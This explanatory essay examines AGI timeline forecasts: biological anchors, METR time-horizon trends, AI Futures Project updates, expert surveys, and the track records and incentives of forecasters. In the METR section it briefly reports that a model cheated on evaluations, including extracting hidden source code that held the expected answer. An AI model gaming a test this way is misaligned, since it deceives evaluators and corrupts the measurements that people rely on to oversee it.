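Nobody could afford fivefold growth for 18 years, so Cotra's model limits spending and also allows for cheaper chips and better algorithms. The choice of H reflects a view about scaling. A language model gets feedback on every token, so choosing a short H means assuming that skills learned this way carry over to projects that take months. Someone who thinks a system has to learn long projects by doing them would choose a long H.

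Cotra's method treats computation as the key bottleneck, as Epoch AI explains. She put 90% of the probability on her biological reference points and kept 10% for the possibility that they were all too low. Her median date for transformative AI was about 2050, and in 2022 she moved it to about 2040. A reader who agrees with LeCun might reserve 60% rather than 10%, which would limit the model's probability of transformative AI by any date to at most 40%.

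In *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* (Cold Takes), Holden Karnofsky accepts most of the criticisms he had heard of the method but defends it as a way to set rough limits on the date. This is a more reasonable use of the estimates, which span 17 powers of ten. That range is far too wide to single out a year, but the estimates can show that a date a few decades away isn't absurd.

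### METR's time horizons

METR's 50% time horizon is the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. It measures what models can do rather than the resources used to build them. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

To find a model's horizon, METR fits a curve to its successes and failures. One way to write such a curve is

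P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

P is the model's chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, h is the 50% horizon, and k sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If h is two hours and k is 1, the model succeeds on 80% of half-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks. A model with this horizon won't necessarily succeed half the time on each two-hour task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that on tasks of roughly two hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

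When a model can do nearly all the tasks, it has too few failures for the curve to show where its success rate drops to half. METR warned in May 2026, when it added Claude Mythos Preview, that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had. In June, METR's result for GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it treated cheating. METR (2026) found that the model cheated more often than any public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code containing the expected answer.

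METR then added longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published the new results on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Faisal (2026), citing The Information, reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that the best models can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months.

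Going from a 40-hour week to a 2,000-hour working year takes 5.6 doublings. The time horizon would reach a working year in the summer of 2028 if it doubled every 3.6 months, or in early 2030 at the older rate of seven months. The starting point matters less than the doubling time. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a plausible systematic error in the human completion times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3, which would move the date by only about four months at the faster rate. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis.

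But a one-year horizon would not mean that an AI could do a year of someone's job. METR gave people and models self-contained tasks that a newcomer could start immediately, whereas employees rely on colleagues and on what they know about the project. In a January 2026 note, METR called speculation about horizons of months or years "fraught", partly because most human projects of that length require collaboration.

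Some readers extrapolated anyway, including Benjamin Todd, founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, who extended the line to the point where models could do half of all multi-month projects. According to Thompson, Sydney Von Arx, who works at METR, said people were reading too much into the graph.

The trend's data points include reasoning models, so extending it doesn't require assuming that larger pre-training runs are enough. Fox's *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* describes these models as a breakthrough that was hard to anticipate. Anyone who extends the trend therefore assumes that researchers will keep finding such methods when they need them.

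### Time horizons in a laboratory's own work

The models did poorly on some of the new tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. So it is unclear how far progress in coding, where a program can check the answer, carries over to choosing a research direction.

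In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compares the METR trend with records of real work. He estimates that models reach 80% success on research tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Estimates based on METR's data are 33 and 41 times as long. A 33-fold gap is only about five doublings, so it would delay a forecast by 18 months at METR's current rate. Naam's more serious claim is that the length of real tasks models can complete is also growing much more slowly than METR's trend.

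OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) helps to explain this. Between March and October 2026, the success rate of its agents rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. A curve of the kind above, fitted to these figures, gives the following horizons:

| | March | October |
|---|---|---|
| 50% success | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
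| 80% success | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 50% horizon doubled about every five months, a little slower than METR's trend, but the 80% horizon hardly changed. Two data points per month are too few to trust the curve, and the 80% figures come from extending it to much shorter tasks than the data cover. Still, the pattern suggests that models were improving quickly at long tasks without becoming much more reliable on short ones. Whether the gap between benchmarks and real work matters for a forecast may therefore depend on how much reliability AGI requires.

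### What the AI Futures forecasts assume

The AI Futures Project, a group led by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, has used these trends to forecast when AI will reach certain milestones. One is the automated coder, an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

In April 2026, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* moved Kokotajlo's median for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028, and his colleague Eli Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. One reason was METR's faster trend. Another was that Kokotajlo, impressed by Claude Opus 4.6, lowered the 80% time horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one. At his doubling time of four months, that judgement alone would bring the date forward by about six months.

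In their August *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) admitted that nobody knows which time horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite one does. They added two methods, one based on AI companies' revenue and the other on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers.

Kokotajlo's median estimates were that current uplift was 2, that an automated coder would raise it to 20, and that uplift minus one doubles every five months. Getting from 1 to 19 takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months, which puts the automated coder in May 2028. But he treated 1.04 as roughly the lowest plausible figure for current uplift, and the same calculation from there gives the spring of 2030.

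All three methods gave similar dates, which Kokotajlo found somewhat reassuring. But the same people chose the parameters for all three, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. AI Futures Project acknowledges that their existing views may have subconsciously biased those choices. The forecasts also assume that development goes as fast as technically feasible, so a pause would not prove them wrong.

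Their model makes an AI's ability depend on "effective compute", which combines training computation with improvements in software. Each tenfold increase in training computation adds a fixed number of points to the Epoch Capabilities Index. In this model, a missing idea can slow progress, but no level of ability requires it.

### The November forecasts

The group's next forecast changed much more. Its main new evidence was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which found that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR thought the true speedup could be between 1.3 and 3 times, and attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to the use of AI in research, though that percentage is also very uncertain.

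In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) inferred that AI had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. In August, they had put the chance of this below 4% even in their most aggressive forecast. They now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 if there is no deliberate slowdown. They define this as an AI that makes a company's human researchers unnecessary, so that the company would prefer AI researchers alone to the best human team without AI. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

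This forecast depends heavily on one uncertain number. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR's estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. If progress is 1.4 times as fast and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI's contribution is a factor of about 1.3 (1 + 0.8 × 0.4). That is at the top of the range that AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected for this year, according to thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Several of the group's simpler extrapolations also use Anthropic's own figures, so their agreement adds less support than agreement among independent sources would.

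The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes METR as confident that faster growth in training computation did not cause the acceleration. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that higher spending and other inputs seem to explain much of it. Both may be true, because a company can spend more on staff and experiments without speeding up the growth of its training runs. Either way, the argument for 2027 now relies less on larger training runs and more on AI systems helping to invent better methods.

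### Waiting for a missing idea

The missing-ingredient argument appears in many replies to such forecasts:

1. AGI requires a certain ability.
2. Larger versions of current systems won't acquire it.
3. Therefore AGI is a long way off.

The conclusion also requires the premise that it will take a long time to find a method that provides the ability. Several prominent critics of scaling don't seem to accept that premise.

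LeCun rejects language models as a route to human-level AI, yet in October 2024 he wrote that reaching it would take several years, if not a decade. He said this was compatible with Sam Altman's estimate of a few thousand days, but added that it could take much longer. In his November 2025 interview with Patel, Sutskever estimated that a system that learns as well as a person would take five to 20 years.

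Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, told Patel in October 2025 that AGI was about a decade away. He said that current agents couldn't remember what they were told or use a computer well, among other limitations. He thought these problems were difficult but solvable, and based his estimate on his experience of how long such work takes. His argument therefore includes the premise about time that others leave out, although his experience is hard for anyone else to check.

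In June 2022 Marcus offered to bet Elon Musk $100,000 that AGI would not arrive by the end of 2029, a claim about timing as well as method. He has continued to argue against short timelines, for instance in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*.

The forecast depends heavily on the unstated premise about how quickly researchers will find the missing ideas. If only one idea is missing and they have a 10% chance of finding it each year, they have a 50% chance of finding it within about seven years. At 3% a year, that takes about 23 years. If AGI needs three separate ideas, and researchers look for all of them at once with a 10% chance a year of finding each, they have a 50% chance of finding all three within about 15 years. Someone can be sure that ideas are missing and still have little evidence for any of these rates.

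New ideas haven't taken effect at a single rate in the past either. The attention mechanism that Bengio and his colleagues proposed in 2014 became the basis of the transformer in 2017, and transformers dominated language modelling within a few years. Backpropagation, by contrast, became well known in 1986, but deep networks didn't win the ImageNet competition until 2012, because computers and datasets were too small for most of that time. A missing idea can therefore take effect quickly if the hardware and data it needs already exist, as they may now.

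The acceleration that METR found may shorten the search for a missing idea, but nobody has measured by how much. If AI doubled the speed at which researchers find new ideas, a ten-year wait would become five years. METR measured the acceleration on well-defined tasks, but the missing idea would presumably come from open-ended research. In that kind of research, the models designed no evaluation that METR's staff found useful. According to The Indian Express, human researchers at Anthropic still direct the work and use AI mainly as an assistant.

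### Pioneers who changed their minds

The appeal to authority is the simpler argument that a claim about AGI is probably true because an expert or a group of experts believes it. This can be reasonable for someone who can't assess the evidence, but only if the expert knows about the question at issue. An expert on how networks learn may not know when somebody will build an AGI.

Hinton is the expert people cite most often. In May 2023, when he left Google, he told the *New York Times* that he had thought AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away or more, but no longer thought so. A few days later he wrote on Twitter that he now predicted five to 20 years, "but without much confidence". Bengio also shortened his estimate, telling a US Senate subcommittee that July that human-level AI had seemed decades or even centuries away, but might now come within a few years or decades.

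These changes carry some weight because Hinton and Bengio had both previously expected a longer wait. But LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with them, drew very different conclusions from the same models, so citing only Hinton or only LeCun hides this disagreement.

Hinton came to think that digital networks might learn better than brains in one respect, because many copies of a network can learn from different data and then share their weights. People can exchange knowledge only slowly, through language. This is a reason to expect AI to surpass people eventually, but it doesn't by itself show when.

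### Why polls on methods and dates differ

A survey of experts doesn't depend on one person's opinion, but it supports a claim only as far as its question matches that claim. In March 2025 an AAAI panel on the future of AI research published a survey of 475 respondents, about two-thirds of them from academia. When asked how likely it was that scaling up current AI approaches would yield AGI, 76% answered "unlikely" or "very unlikely".

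The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies the accuracy of predictions, surveyed its expert panel in April and May 2026 and published the results in June as "Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines". Superforecasters are people with unusually good records in forecasting competitions. AI Impacts, a research group that surveys AI researchers, published its latest results in September 2026, but its respondents had answered in December 2024.

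| Survey | What it asked | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| AAAI panel | Will scaling up current approaches yield AGI? | 76% said it was unlikely or very unlikely |
| Forecasting Research Institute | When will AGI exist, if it exists before 2100? | Experts' median 2050, superforecasters' 2047 |
| AI Impacts | When will AI reach human level? | Median 2042 |

The AAAI survey asked whether a method would work, while the other two asked when AGI would arrive. A respondent who expects someone to find a better method can say both that scaling is very unlikely to work and that AGI will arrive in 2035. LeCun's statements fit this combination. Someone else could believe that scaling would work but expect AGI only after 2050, because nobody will pay for large enough computers. The 76% figure therefore doesn't contradict short timelines, although people often cite it as if it did. The phrase "current approaches"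 is also unclear, since reasoning models already combined pre-training with reinforcement learning when the survey came out.

The Forecasting Research Institute's median forecast of 2050 is based on a demanding definition of AGI, which requires AI to be better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The forecast is also conditional on most panelists agreeing before 2100 that AGI exists, to which the median expert gave an 80% chance. These answers imply about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050 (half of 80%), so the overall chance reaches 50% only after 2050.

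Small changes in the wording of a survey question can shift forecasts more than years of AI progress do. In its 2023 survey, AI Impacts asked some researchers when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people, and asked others when all occupations would become fully automatable. The first group's forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047, and the second group's gave a 50% chance by 2116. An AI that can do every task should be able to do every job, so the 69-year gap suggests that many respondents didn't have a settled view. This is a good reason not to rely heavily on the 2042 figure either. Its respondents also answered just after OpenAI released the full version of o1, before most of the progress in reasoning models.

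### How earlier forecasts turned out

Supporters of deep learning have sometimes predicted advances much too early. Hinton's 2015 remarks about common sense are hard to score, but in 2016 he said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years. Hospitals still employed and trained radiologists well after 2021. In 2025 he told the *New York Times* that he had meant only image analysis, and that he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. Radiologists also talk to doctors and decide what to examine, so concluding from a forecast about image analysis that hospitals should stop training them is the same mistake as reading a METR horizon as a measure of whole jobs.

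Marcus's forecasts have failed in the other direction. In 2018 he wrote that deep learning might well be approaching a wall, and "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall" followed in March 2022. A wall suggests that progress will stop, but it continued, with ChatGPT appearing eight months after the essay and GPT-4 four months after that. Marcus could reply that the essay was about reliability and reasoning, which larger networks still lacked, and both models did make up facts. Neither the 2018 claim nor the essay gave a measure or a date by which others could judge it.

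Marcus's later bets are more useful because they set specific tests and a deadline. He offered Musk one, which Musk didn't accept, that listed five tests, including cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen and writing 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description. Marcus would lose if AI passed three of them by the end of 2029, so he could lose even if AI failed the cooking test.

Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, agreed to a bet with Gary Marcus in December 2024. The bet lists ten tasks, including writing a book good enough for a Pulitzer Prize. If AI can do at least eight by the end of 2027, Marcus gives $2,000 to charity. If not, Brundage gives $20,000. At those stakes, Brundage needs a 91% chance of winning to break even, although he may have had other reasons to accept.

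*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed forecast that can already be partly tested. It describes month by month how AI might become superhuman. Kokotajlo and colleagues later added that 2027 had been their most likely single year, while their medians were somewhat later. Both can be true if the forecast has a long tail of later dates. For example, a forecaster might give 2027 a 20% chance, more than any other year, and still put the chance that AGI comes after 2029 above 50%.

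GPT-5 reached an 80% horizon of only 25 minutes in August 2025. The scenario's curve showed four hours by the end of that year, and a commenter on the forum thread *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) called GPT-5's result strong evidence against the curve. He couldn't see how any model would reach eight times GPT-5's horizon in 2025. Claude Mythos Preview reached about four hours in early 2026, according to Naam. The curve was only a few months too early, and a single disappointing model had been a poor reason to reject it.

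By August 2026 the AI Futures Project judged that events were moving at 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace, so by that measure its forecasts had been too fast. It also listed predictions that were clearly wrong, such as that China would merge its main AI projects by mid-2026. In November, Lifland and colleagues wrote that the acceleration from AI was five months ahead of the scenario, so by that measure the forecasts had been too slow. The revisions show that they respond to evidence, but their dates can shift by a year or more after a single report. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi thinks some people have overreacted to it, and puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

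### What claimants stand to gain

AI companies benefit when investors believe that AGI is near and that it requires enormous computers, which only a few companies can afford. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when it invited METR to examine its research, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). A finding that its progress has doubled could make those shares more attractive. It could also strengthen the case for regulation or a pause, which might cost Anthropic money. Anthropic's chief executive had called for slower development during METR's review.

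Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said the details were commercially sensitive and might help others go faster. He admitted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. His reasons may be sincere, but readers still have to trust METR's judgement. OpenAI's published success rates are easier to analyse, though OpenAI chose what to measure and release.

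Start-ups with a different method have the opposite interest. LeCun's AMI Labs, Sutton's Oak Lab and Sutskever's Safe Superintelligence are more attractive to investors if the largest companies are missing something important. Marcus has founded two AI companies, sold one of them to Uber, and writes books and a newsletter about the failings of current AI. Naam seeks paid subscribers for a newsletter and claims in its title that the most important charts are wrong. Academic researchers also have an interest, because few of them can afford a large training run and their work matters more if progress depends on ideas. Academics made up most of the AAAI sample.

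Forecasters gain readers and influence from dramatic dates. The AI Futures Project also campaigns for a slowdown, which an early date makes more urgent. But Kokotajlo has been willing to act against his financial interest. When he left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company and risked losing about $2 million in shares, according to Sözcü's *Her şeyini riske atıp uyardı*. OpenAI later let him keep them. His refusal is good evidence that he believes what he says, but not that his dates are accurate.

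Funding and status influenced this debate long before the current companies existed. In *Neurons Spike Back* (2018), the sociologists Dominique Cardon, Jean-Philippe Cointet and Antoine Mazières trace the rivalry between symbolic AI and neural networks back to the 1950s. Supporters of symbolic AI long mocked and excluded neural network researchers, whose work most people did not then call artificial intelligence. After 2010, large datasets and faster computers made neural networks successful, and their supporters took over the field's name and ambitions.

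That history gives both groups a reason to make large claims, because the winners have had more say over which research counts as AI. It also shows that an argument can be right even when the people making it have a stake in it. The researchers who defended neural networks in the 1990s had built their careers on the technology, and they turned out to be right about its potential.
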